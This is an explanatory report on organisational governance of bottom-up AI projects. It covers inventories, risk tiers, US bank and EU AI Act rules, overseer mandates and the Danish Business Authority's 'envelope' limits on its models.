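Like the reviewers, the central team has too few hours to examine every project closely, and it doesn't know about some projects at all. It needs an inventory, a list of the organisation's AI systems, to keep track of projects. It can divide its hours by assigning each project a risk tier, which sets how much review and monitoring the project gets.

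### What goes into the inventory?

A good entry lets someone who has never heard of a system find it, see what it may do and switch it off. If the insurer's claims team had registered the triage model, the entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry for the triage model |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Claims team leader; a named senior handler |
| Purpose | Sorts new claims into two queues; does not decide payments |
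| Data | Closed claims from past years, except one flood year; new claims every day |
| Permissions | Reads the claims database; writes a score to one shared table |
| State | In use; version 4; threshold 0.7 |
| Other users of the output | Finance, for its forecast; the fraud unit, for its reports |
| Overseer and off switch | Senior handler; a setting on the team leader's screen that returns all claims to the ordinary queue |
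| Tier and next review | Medium; in a year, or sooner if the use or permissions change |

The purpose needs the most careful wording. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", its new term for AI. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), reports that the OCC suggests banks describe a system's boundaries in terms they can test. For example, if the stated purpose is "sorts new claims into two queues", a reviewer can see at once that finance is using the scores for something else, whereas "helps with claims" would cover almost any use. Under the framework, a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

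According to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, the law firm Polsinelli recommends that banks also list tools they are only considering and AI features inside vendors' products. That is sensible for a bank with staff to maintain the list. In a smaller organisation, a long form would discourage people from registering projects, and the answers would soon go out of date. For most projects, it would be enough to ask for the owner, purpose, data, permissions and state.

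### When should a team register?

Most experiments end within a week or two, and a list full of abandoned scripts would make the important systems harder to find. A team can therefore wait until one of four things happens:

- the system starts to use live data
- a second person starts to use it
- it gains write access, meaning permission to change records or send messages
- its output affects a person, such as a customer or a job applicant.

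The analyst could have trained and tested the triage model on old claims without registering it, although privacy rules might have applied to the export from the first day. The project met two of the conditions when two colleagues tried the scores on new claims that Friday, and a third as soon as a customer waited longer because of a score.

These triggers are a rule of thumb, but they suit bottom-up projects because a builder can notice each event without knowing any regulations. They also work when nobody decides to launch the system. Similarly, according to Mayer Brown, under the OCC framework a use that a bank has approved for internal research may need further review before it affects customers or decisions.

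### Finding what nobody registered

Spending records are an easy place to start, because they show subscriptions, cloud bills and expense claims for AI services. Access keys often reveal more, because a program that calls a vendor's model or a company database usually identifies itself with a key, which is a long password issued for that purpose. A list of keys with their owners and dates of last use can identify agents whose builders have left. Network logs show which computers connect to AI vendors, so they can also reveal the use of free accounts, which don't appear in spending records.

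All of these searches might have missed the triage model. The analyst trained it on her own computer with access she already had, so it needed no new key and sent no claims to a vendor. The central team might learn from the logs that she used a coding assistant, but not what she built. The claims database's log would be more useful, because a script that reads every new claim at two in the morning leaves a different pattern from a handler who opens one claim at a time. The team could also ask finance where its column of scores comes from.

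Two searches together can give a rough idea of how many projects are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one search finds n₁ projects, another finds n₂, and m projects appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a search of spending records finds 60 projects, a search of access keys finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The key search found two thirds of the projects known from spending. If its 80 projects are also two thirds of the total, the organisation has about 120. The two searches found 100 different projects, so both would have missed about 20.

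The estimate assumes that a project found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. But a paid service often comes with a key, so the searches overlap more and the estimate is too low. It also misses projects like the triage model, which neither search can find. The central team should treat 120 as a probable minimum.

### Voluntary registration, an amnesty or a condition?

Voluntary registration takes few resources and causes little resentment, but it mostly reaches conscientious teams that have heard of the inventory. A team that expects a registered tool to spend months in review has a good reason not to register it.

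An amnesty removes some of the fear. For a limited period, say six weeks, the organisation promises not to punish anyone for having failed to register. The promise also has to extend to the tool, because the claims handlers may worry less about a reprimand than about losing their scores. The central team could let each declared system keep running during its review unless it finds an urgent danger. An amnesty cannot waive legal duties, so if a declaration reveals a leak of customer data, the organisation may have to report the leak. If amnesties were frequent, teams would learn to wait for the next one.

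The organisation can instead make registration a condition for something the team needs, such as a database connection, an access key or computing power. This doesn't depend on goodwill, and it reaches builders when they already have to ask for something. It fails where the centre doesn't control the resource, as with the analyst's existing access to claims. It also fails if registration means a month's wait, because teams will borrow a colleague's key. A builder who registers a low-tier project should get the key the same day.

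No trial comparing the three approaches seems to exist, so the choice depends more on incentives than on evidence. An amnesty works best for existing projects, and a registration requirement works best for new ones. An organisation could therefore run an amnesty once, then require registration for access to keys and data. If keys expired each year unless the owner renewed them, the organisation could also see which projects no longer have an owner.

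### What makes a project high-risk?

The central team can rate each project on five factors. Severity is how bad a plausible failure would be. Reversibility is whether anyone could undo it, which is easy if a claim went to the wrong queue and impossible if a letter disclosed a customer's illness. The number of people affected matters because a small error repeated 10,000 times can do more harm than one large error. Autonomy is how much the system does before a person has to agree. Permissions are what the system's account can do, including things the builder never intended.

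According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC framework includes similar factors, along with the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of explaining the output, and links to other systems. Technical sophistication is not a good substitute for any of these. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

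Averaging the ratings can hide a serious risk. On a scale from 1 to 3, a tool that advises a company nurse on whether employees are fit to work at height might score 3 for both severity and reversibility, because someone could fall and die. It might score 1 on each of the other factors, because it assesses few people, only gives advice and cannot change any records. The average is 1.8, which looks like a medium risk. It is safer to let severity and reversibility set the minimum tier and let the other factors only raise it.

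The OCC also allows banks to consider the degree of human oversight when they classify a system. This is reasonable if the oversight works, but people in the experiments on approval screens approved many unsafe requests. Before an organisation lowers a project's tier because somebody approves each action, it should test how many bad actions that person stops.

There is no standard number of tiers. The OCC framework gives four as an example, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as the most critical and Tier 4 as the least. Other organisations may number tiers the opposite way, so plain labels such as low, medium and high are safer. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier.

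A project's tier can also become wrong without any error in the original rating. The triage model was a low-tier project when two handlers were trying it, but not once finance relied on it. The central team should ask for a new assessment when a project gets:

- a new purpose or a new group of users
- new data, or permission to do something it could not do before
- a different underlying model, including a vendor's upgrade
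- many more cases, or fewer human approvals
- a serious incident.

The owner may not notice that a change matters, so it helps to list the likely reasons for reassessment in the inventory entry from the start, for example "reassess if anyone outside the claims department uses the scores".

### Which guidance can an organisation borrow?

Three sets of guidance are common starting points. The AI Risk Management Framework, first published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, groups the work of managing AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI projects. US bank regulators' guidance on models is older than both.

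| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Calls for one, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities | Asks for records of the data, tools, computing and people behind AI systems | Describes a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice |
| Depth of review | Depends on the risk the organisation is willing to accept | Depends on risk assessments and on effects on people and society | Depends on how material the model is to the bank |
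| Outside check | None; use is voluntary | An auditor can certify the management system | Examiners may discuss it, but it sets no enforceable standards |

None of them specifies which tier an insurer's triage model belongs in. The NIST framework is free and easy to adopt in part, so it is a good checklist for an organisation that is just starting. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense when customers want a certificate, though the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

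The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the current bank guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had set the pattern for model risk management at banks, so older articles about the guidance may be out of date. The regulators expect the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

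The guidance's central idea is materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on it) with its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to know that it exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. This is close to what most bottom-up projects need. The guidance also says banks should consider risk in aggregate, because several models may share data or assumptions. If twelve teams build low-tier tools on the same vendor's model, one upgrade can change all twelve at once. An inventory that records each tool's underlying model would let the central team find them.

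The April guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a simple payment agent is excluded for both reasons. The OCC's framework, which OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced on 4 November, covers generative AI and agents at the banks the OCC supervises. It guides examiners and creates no new requirements. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said in April that the regulators also planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so the guidance may change again.

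### When does building a tool make the employer a provider?

An organisation in the EU cannot choose every tier itself. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the AI Act bans some practices, sets heavy duties for high-risk systems, requires transparency for systems such as chatbots, and classes most other AI as minimal-risk.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, education, biometrics, law enforcement, and pricing life and health insurance. The second is AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, which already have to meet EU safety laws under Annex I.

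Suppose the retailer's recruitment team connects a vendor's language model to a folder of CVs and has it rank the applicants. Annex III lists recruitment. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. Ranking applicants by their personal characteristics would normally count as profiling, so the tool is very likely to be high-risk.

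According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*, the Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that builds or commissions an AI system and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name, even free of charge. The retailer is therefore the provider of the ranking system, even though it doesn't sell it, while the vendor is the provider of the underlying language model. If the retailer had bought a finished ranking product and used it as the seller intended, it would normally be only a deployer.

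A company can also become the provider of a system that someone else made. Under Article 25, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruiter who sets up the office chatbot to rank applicants might make her employer a provider, even if she thinks she has only changed some settings.

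The difference matters because a provider has many more duties. Besides the duty to design for human oversight, In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* lists a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documentation, event logs, a conformity assessment before launch and monitoring afterwards. Three recruiters could hardly do all this in their spare time. Including the question "Does it help to choose, assess or manage people?" on a registration form would let the central team warn them before they build much.

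The retailer has some time to prepare. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I.

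European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, give the same dates. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. By October only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. Legal 500 nevertheless advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards arrive.

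If the retailer starts using its ranking tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the tool only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities don't get this open-ended exemption. The exemption may not last long for a bottom-up project, because teams keep changing their tools, and the retailer could have to argue over whether a new model or rewritten instructions were a significant change. Data protection and discrimination law already apply either way.

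### What does tiering save?

An invented budget shows why an organisation would bother with tiers. Suppose the central team finds 120 projects and sets the following hours of review for each:

| Tier | Projects | Hours per project each year | Total hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 84 | 1 | 84 |
| Medium | 27 | 12 | 324 |
| High | 9 | 80 | 720 |
| All | 120 | | 1,128 |

If the team treated all 120 projects as high-tier, it would need 9,600 hours, or six full-time reviewers at 1,600 working hours a year. Under the tiered system it needs fewer than one. The nine high-tier projects take 64 per cent of the hours under the tiered system, which seems right if they could do most of the harm.

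The saving depends on putting projects in the right tier. If the team rates a low-tier project as high, it wastes 79 hours, almost as much as it spends on all 84 low-tier projects together. If it rates a high-tier project as low, it saves 79 hours but may miss a serious fault. The expected extra loss is

q × (d_full − d_short) × L,

where q is the chance that the project has a serious fault, d_full and d_short are the chances that the full and short reviews catch it in time, and L is the loss if they don't. Suppose the recruitment tool ends up in the low tier. With a 20 per cent chance of a fault, a 50 per cent chance that 80 hours of review would catch it, a 5 per cent chance that one hour would, and a loss of £400,000, the expected extra loss is 0.2 × 0.45 × £400,000 = £36,000. At £60 an hour, the mistake saves £4,740. The full review would be worth its cost for any loss above about £53,000.

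The formula counts only what the retailer would lose. Applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected would also lose, and most would never find out about the mistake.

### Won't teams understate their own risk?

A team that rates its own project has a reason to choose the low tier, which means one hour of questions instead of 80. It may also understate the risk by mistake. The claims team would have called its model harmless because it didn't know about the finance forecast. The AI Act has the same weakness, since the provider of a recruitment tool normally carries out its own conformity assessment.

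The central team can reduce the problem by asking project teams for facts instead of ratings. A project team can give a convenient answer to "Is this project high-risk?", but it would have to lie to avoid the right answer to "Can it send a message that nobody has read?" The central team can then work out the tier from the answers and compare them with its own records. For example, if a project team says its project only reads data, the project should not have an account that can delete it.

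Random checks help less than one might expect. If three of the 84 low-tier projects belong in the high tier and the central team examines 20 at random, it has a 56 per cent chance of examining at least one of the three. A program could compare the declared permissions of all 84 with the account records in a few minutes, and would probably catch more of the dangerous mistakes. Random checks are still useful for errors that the records don't show, such as a low-tier rating for a tool whose advice everyone follows without question.

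Independence also helps. The Federal Reserve warns of conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it, and asks for challenge from experts with enough standing to get changes made. The central team also has a conflict of interest, because its review time is limited. If its nine high-tier reviews already fill the year, it doesn't have the 80 hours needed for a tenth, and it may be tempted to accept a "medium" rating that it would have questioned at the start of the year. It should settle each project's tier before checking how many hours are left, and report any shortage to whoever sets its budget.

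## Who should have authority to approve, watch and stop a project?

A risk tier determines how much review a project gets, but the project also needs people with the authority to review it, approve it for use, watch it afterwards and stop it. At the insurer, the central team might approve the triage model, a senior handler might watch it, and the team leader might switch it off. If these roles aren't assigned in advance, a handler who notices a fault has to find out whose permission she needs while the model keeps sorting claims.

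### Central, local or shared authority?

An organisation can have a central team approve every project, let each unit govern its own, or set common rules centrally and train people inside the units to apply them.

| | Central approval | Each unit governs itself | Common rules, applied locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the work | The unit; the central team learns about it from documents | The unit | The unit, including its trained reviewer |
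| Who is independent | The central team | Often nobody | The central team; the local reviewer only partly |
| Where queues form | At the central team, for every project | Seldom anywhere | At the central team for high-tier projects; at a local reviewer who has another job |
| How it fails | Teams hide projects, or reviewers approve what they don't understand | Safeguards vary, and incidents stay inside the unit | The central team and the unit each assume that the other is watching |

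Some companies have largely centralised approval. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes central teams of AI practitioners and domain experts that choose which AI ideas the company pursues, staff the projects and check that they comply with regulation. Such a team can apply the same standard to everyone, and it has no stake in the claims department's model.

Its main weakness is the queue. Suppose a central team can review μ projects a month on average and the units submit λ. If projects arrive at random and the length of reviews varies widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision as

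T = 1 / (μ − λ).

A team that can review ten projects a month and receives eight takes half a month on average to return each one. If it receives 9.5, the average rises to two months, although the workload has grown by less than a fifth. An analyst with a two-week experiment will probably not wait for a central team that is busy 95 per cent of the time, even though that team may look efficient to whoever sets its budget.

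Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026) studied an organisation in a highly regulated field for a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Minimum Viable Governance*, an online summary of their briefing, describes it as a financial firm they call FinCo. FinCo had review committees, a secure internal chatbot and a comprehensive policy that took almost a year to write, yet it ended up with more shadow AI than before. The policy may not have caused the increase, because AI use was also growing quickly in many firms without such a policy.

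Letting each business unit oversee its own projects avoids the wait for central approval but makes protection uneven. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines a multinational group with more than 50 largely independent business units. The group's charter of AI principles formally applied to every unit, but the group was still developing a way to check compliance. Whether a unit followed the charter depended heavily on personal relationships and on having a local enthusiast. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others measured only performance. Units often had no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling anyone else.

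The researchers relied on interviews and documents, had no direct access to code or system data, and did not measure harm. Five of the nine researchers work for the luxury group LVMH. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate such faults. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) describes how they can prevent an organization from correcting the cause of an incident. If nobody can trace the incident to a responsible unit, owner or audit trail, nobody can establish its origin or extent.

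Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose that the group set minimum standards, such as a common form for describing models and a checklist for finding high-risk uses. A central team would supply tools, training and advice, and the units would apply the rules, monitor their models and report incidents. *For AI Productivity Gains, Let Team Leaders Write the Rules*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, argues for a similar division of authority because judgement about the work is local. This is a good reason to let team leaders write working rules, but a weaker reason to let them judge their own projects, because they also have targets to meet.

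When groups share authority, it can also be unclear who should act next. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank whose fraud model produced good alerts that staff mishandled. Some alerts went unresolved because no group clearly owned the next step, and customer service sometimes contacted clients before the fraud team had checked the alert. The bank mapped the process and assigned each decision to a particular group. For example, it gave fraud analysts clearer authority to close weak alerts.

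No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how well oversight works under the three arrangements. Surveys show only how common they are. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a McKinsey survey in which 57 per cent of respondents described AI risk and compliance as centralised, 30 per cent as hybrid and 13 per cent as distributed. In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, 22 of 36 respondents reported top-down decisions on adopting generative AI. Thorogood and Woerner (2025) link different ways of running IT to different average outcomes, but they studied IT as a whole, not AI oversight. A group with 50 units could learn more by introducing shared rules in half of them first and comparing how many planted faults each half catches.

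### What if the person who can fix the model doesn't answer for it?

Any of these arrangements can fail if the people who have a reason to fix a system are not the people who can fix it. *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper by Grote, Parker and Crowston in the Academy of Management Review, calls the remedy control-accountability alignment.

They define control as something a person has. She controls a system if she understands what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. A team leader who can move a threshold but doesn't know how this will affect the queue has a control point but very little control. Accountability is a relationship between a person and a forum, such as her employer, a regulator or a court. She has to explain and justify her conduct to the forum, which can question and judge her, and she may face consequences.

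Grote and colleagues argue that control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do it, so the risk falls when the same people have both. A person may instead be accountable for results she cannot influence, or influence results without being accountable for them. These two problems often occur together, because someone who controls a system can pass the blame to someone who does not. Applying Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer would show that the blamed person lacks power. Grote and colleagues' theory adds that the person with the power also needs a reason to use it.

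Who should answer for the results depends on how far the system adapts by itself:

- If the model is simple and leaves the final decision to users who understand it, the users answer for the results. The builder answers for whether the model works and whether users have the means to control it.
- If the model is complex but its parameters are fixed, users have partial control at best. The builder answers for the results because she can limit where and how people use the model.
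- If a deep neural network keeps learning from new data, even the builder has only partial control. She can test and monitor it and keep it within an envelope, a set of limits around the model. For example, a face recognition system that learned from well-lit photos might accept only such photos. If she can't establish enough control to answer for how the system works, senior management has to.

Now suppose the insurer's analyst kept the right to edit the triage script when she moved to the pricing department. She can retrain the model or change its threshold, but her new manager judges her on prices, so she has no reason to spend a day on the model when it starts to drift. The claims team leader has to explain to her director why disputed claims take so long, but she can't change the script. She may tell the handlers to ignore the scores, which helps her own team but leaves finance using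 them. *The HALO Model* describes a similar gap in health care, where models often come from analytic teams with limited ties to the staff who will rely on them.

The insurer could fix the mismatch by giving the team leader an off switch, a threshold setting and a short explanation of what each does. It could also make the analyst responsible for repairs, for instance by reserving two days of her month for the model and having the claims director comment on that work in her appraisal. If pricing won't release her, the claims team needs a new builder. The analyst should then lose her editing rights on the day the new builder takes over, because letting her keep them "in case something breaks" would leave the mismatch in place.

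Grote and colleagues expect people to reach such arrangements by negotiation. If the analyst and the team leader each treat it as a contest, both will try to keep control and avoid blame. In an integrative negotiation, they look for an exchange that helps both. The analyst could hand over the threshold, which she doesn't want to manage, and get fewer calls. In return, the team leader could have handlers record wrong scores in a form that makes retraining easier. Such exchanges are more likely if both share information, try to see the other's position and accept that everyone involved is accountable for the risk. The paper also recommends "decentralized governance", by which it means that the parties agree on the rules together and share responsibility for them, not that each unit governs itself.

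The paper gives an example of what such cooperation can achieve. Researchers working with a public health agency on a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool had planned a complex model. After long consultation, they chose a slightly less accurate one that everyone involved could understand.

None of the theory's six propositions has been tested directly, though related research gives some support. In earlier studies, people found accountability less stressful when they had more autonomy in their jobs, and accountability reduced biases in their decisions only if they understood those biases. The theory also assumes that one company builds a system for another. The insurer's claims and pricing teams have the same chief executive, who can reassign duties without renegotiating a contract, but the claims team has no contract to enforce if the pricing team ignores it.

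Customers do not take part in the negotiation either, and the theory accounts for their interests only indirectly. The analyst and the team leader could agree on a threshold that suits them both but makes customers with difficult claims wait too long, so someone outside the negotiation has to check their agreement.

### Builder, reviewer and auditor

Banks usually divide this checking between two groups. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a bank's model for deciding whether to raise customers' credit limits. Its builders write a document that covers the training data, the cases near the threshold and tests for discrimination. An independent model-risk unit uses the document to judge the model, with help from credit and regulatory experts. Internal audit then verifies that everyone followed the required steps, which an auditor can do without being able to build a model. The model goes live only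 after this audit.

At another bank, a committee records each project's risk tier, its compulsory checks and the people who may approve changes. The bank built these requirements into its lending software so that staff cannot skip a check. The business side and the risk side must both agree to any exception. This account comes from public documents and interviews with senior staff at seven organisations, including Barclays, Lloyds and Microsoft. The interviewees may have described the procedure as it should work, and the article doesn't compare losses with and without it.

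A second check adds little if the reviewer shares the builder's assumptions. Suppose the builder's tests miss 40 of 100 serious faults. A reviewer who designs her own tests might catch half of those, leaving 20. If she reuses the builder's test data, she will miss most of the same faults. She might catch only four, leaving 36, and the organisation would still record that two people had tested the model.

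A firm with 30 employees can't afford a model-risk unit and an audit department, but it can forbid builders to approve their own work and set up its software so that a change goes live only after a second person accepts it from their own account. Two teams can review each other's projects, though they may become lenient if each expects a favour in return. The firm could pay an outsider to spend a few days reviewing a high-tier project. Once a year, the firm's accountant or a board member could act as auditor by picking three projects and asking for evidence that somebody reviewed them.

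The reviewer doesn't always need technical skill. One organisation in Lanzolla and colleagues' research ran 100 existing client files through each new lending model and had relationship managers compare the results with their own judgement. The model's builders then investigated the disagreements. The claims team could do this in a day or two, though the exercise is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the model mishandles 2 per cent of claims, 100 random files have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one mishandled claim. If it mishandles 0.5 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent.

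Small organisations usually have to give one person several roles. The person who builds a model can monitor it day to day, since she will often notice a fault first. But someone else should approve it, check its results from time to time and be able to stop it.

### What should an overseer's post include?

Making a person the overseer achieves little if the rest of her job stays the same. Besides the power, knowledge and motivation to act, she needs an intervention that is feasible, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and it may not be if it takes too much effort or costs too much. An organisation can turn these general conditions into a written mandate. For the overseer of the retailer's refund model, it might look like this:

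| Provision | What the mandate says |
|---|---|
| Named deputy | A colleague takes over during holidays and illness, and does the job alone one day a month |
| Protected time | Two hours a day, which the shift manager may not use for other work |
| Access to logs | She can read every decision and every change of settings; the builder can't edit the log |
| Right to stop | She may pause automatic refunds without permission; a restart needs a second person's agreement |
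| Route past the line manager | She may report directly to the central team, which has to reply within two working days |
| Protection from reprisal | Nobody may penalise her for a reasonable pause, even if the model was working correctly |

No study seems to have tested these provisions together, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning. The deputy needs practice because a person who has never used the off switch will hesitate. It must also be clear whether the overseer or the deputy is on duty. The amount of protected time should depend on the task. An overseer who reads 60 decisions a day, at two minutes each, needs two hours a day.

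The right to stop without permission saves time when a stop is urgent. If the overseer has to wait 40 minutes for a manager to answer the phone, the refund model makes another 400 decisions. A restart is less urgent, so the mandate can require a second person for it.

She should often stop the model when she is far from sure that it has a fault. Let p be the probability of a fault, L the loss that a pause would prevent if there is one, and C the cost of the pause. Stopping is worthwhile if

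pL > C, or p > C/L.

If an hour's pause costs £500 in overtime and an hour of faulty refunds costs £10,000, she should stop the model whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent. If she stopped it each time the chance was 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 pauses would be unnecessary. If her manager treats each of those pauses as a mistake, she will learn to wait for proof before stopping the model.

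This is the main reason to protect her from reprisal. Grote and colleagues also suggest that organisations make sure staff are not punished for overriding a system's recommendations. Open punishment is easy to forbid, but a manager can also give her worse shifts or a less favourable appraisal. For a year after a pause, someone outside her department could check decisions about her pay and duties. She also needs a route past her line manager, because the head of customer service owns the refund model and has targets that depend on it, so he is the wrong person to decide whether her warning goes further.

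Agreed criteria for stopping a project make the decision less personal, because the overseer is following a rule instead of criticising a colleague's work. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists predefined escalation and explicit criteria for suspending or retiring a system among the recurring recommendations, though it does not present them as a validated checklist.

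### Does central approval or local loyalty do more damage?

Supporters of local authority object that central approval stops useful projects. This loss is hard to measure because nobody records the models that analysts decide not to build. The objection is convincing for small experiments but weaker for a tool that ranks job applicants, because a month's delay does less harm than a year of rejecting suitable people.

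Supporters of central authority reply that local overseers will not stop their colleagues' work. An overseer in the claims team has lunch with the builder, depends on the scores to get through her own queue and may report to the project's owner. Nobody seems to have measured this reluctance directly in AI projects, but it is plausible, and if it were common, one would expect incidents to stay inside a business unit. *Making the Right Thing* offers some evidence on the other side. Practitioners who compared several AI ideas together rejected some of them mainly for ethical reasons. But those were early ideas, and it is probably harder to reject a working tool that a colleague has spent three months building and twelve people use every day.

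The two objections concern different decisions, so an organisation can address much of both. Units can approve their own low-tier projects under common rules, while the central team approves high-tier ones. In the invented budget for 120 projects, the 84 low-tier ones used 84 of the 1,128 review hours. Letting the units approve them would save the central team about 7 per cent of its review time but take 70 per cent of projects out of its queue. The central team would still see these projects in the inventory and could challenge their tier.

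The central team could have ten working days to respond to a medium-tier proposal. If it misses that deadline, the unit may run a small trial in which the system can read data but not change records or contact customers. Silence should never count as approval for a high-tier project, because dangerous projects would then be easiest to launch when the central team was too busy to respond.

An organisation can draw on both local knowledge and independence by letting a local overseer and a central team each stop a system alone. Suppose the local overseer would stop a seriously faulty system with a probability of 40 per cent, because she is reluctant, and the central team with a probability of 30 per cent, because it sees less. If they act independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 per cent. If both have to agree, the chance falls to 12 per cent. Letting either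 stop the system also produces more unnecessary pauses, so it works best where the project team has kept a manual process ready. If a pause would itself endanger people, as it might in a hospital, the mandate should name a safe fallback and require the overseer to switch to that instead of turning the system off.

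## How did one public agency keep unexplainable models within limits?

An overseer can often stop a model whose answers nobody can explain, but the Danish Business Authority also limited in advance what data such models could receive and how their output could be used. The agency has about 700 employees and keeps Denmark's register of about 809,000 companies. Each year it receives about 292,000 annual statements, more than 400 per employee.

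*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) describes eight of a public agency's machine learning projects. One model estimated the likelihood that somebody had set up a new company to commit fraud. Another, called Signature, looked for a signature on the documents that founders submit. Four more checked asset valuations, accounting policies for property, identity documents and industry codes. A quarter of the industry codes were wrong. The agency supplied a bankruptcy model to outside advisers who help struggling firms, and planned a model to recommend content on its web portal.

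### Did the projects come from below?

In 2017 the agency set up a Machine Learning Lab and hired its own data scientists, partly to save money and partly to keep the knowledge in-house. Caseworkers, the officials who handle companies' filings, proposed most of the projects, and the data scientists worked with them to build prototypes. A steering committee decided whether to put each model into use, and outside consulting firms installed and maintained the ones it approved. Caseworkers remained responsible for judging whether the models worked and for having them retrained.

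The projects were only partly bottom-up. The ideas came from people who knew the work, but a central lab built the models and a committee approved them, so none could spread from one employee to another as the insurer's triage model did. The researchers don't say who proposed which project.

The researchers held 21 interviews with 14 people between August 2018 and October 2020, and checked project documents and the lab's code. One researcher spent about every other working day at the agency and kept a diary, first as a consultant and later as a doctoral student whom the agency half funded. Nine of the 14 interviewees worked in the lab and only two were caseworkers inside the agency, so the evidence about the caseworkers' influence comes largely from data scientists.

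### Where does the idea of an envelope come from?

In robotics, a work envelope is the space a robot's arm can reach. Factories mark it with stripes on the floor and keep people out, so the robot doesn't have to recognise and avoid them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the idea to machines in general. A dishwasher works well because its designers built a closed box around a simple mechanism. A humanoid robot at the kitchen sink would have to deal with whatever it found there, and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate and scrub it.

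Floridi used envelopes to explain when machines succeed, while Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, uses them to decide when it is acceptable to rely on a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow. He argues that people first need to know the machine's training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, meaning the situations in which it will operate. A doctor using a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless, for example, can know all five without knowing how the program reaches its answer. If she learns that the training photographs showed mostly fair skin, she knows not to trust the program on darker skin without further tests.

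A strict limit on one of the five can make up for a loose limit on another. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can produce only legal moves. Robbins points out that it would stay harmless even if somebody fed it live video from security cameras around the world. A driverless car's outputs can kill people, and it also has to handle an endless variety of situations.

### What did each envelope limit?

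The researchers recognised four of Robbins's five envelopes in the agency's existing practices, although its developers had not taken their methods from him. They call the approach sociotechnical because every limit depended on people as well as software. Some limits were also control points, such as a threshold that caseworkers could move, while others took effect before anyone used the model.

The agency discovered that it needed to limit Signature's inputs when an outside tester gave the model a picture of a wooden toy animal and it classified the picture as a signed document. The model was trained only on documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The lab built a filter to remove images that weren't documents, and the agency changed its workflow to run the filter first.

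The lab also divided work among small models with narrow tasks and connected them loosely, so that a fault in one was less likely to spread. Jason, a team leader there, described this as feeding the dragon "one little biscuit at a time". Caseworkers helped maintain the boundaries after launch. They could adjust some models' thresholds or "mute" a model, which meant they stopped using its output. They muted one model because they found its output useless, and the lab took it down for retraining.

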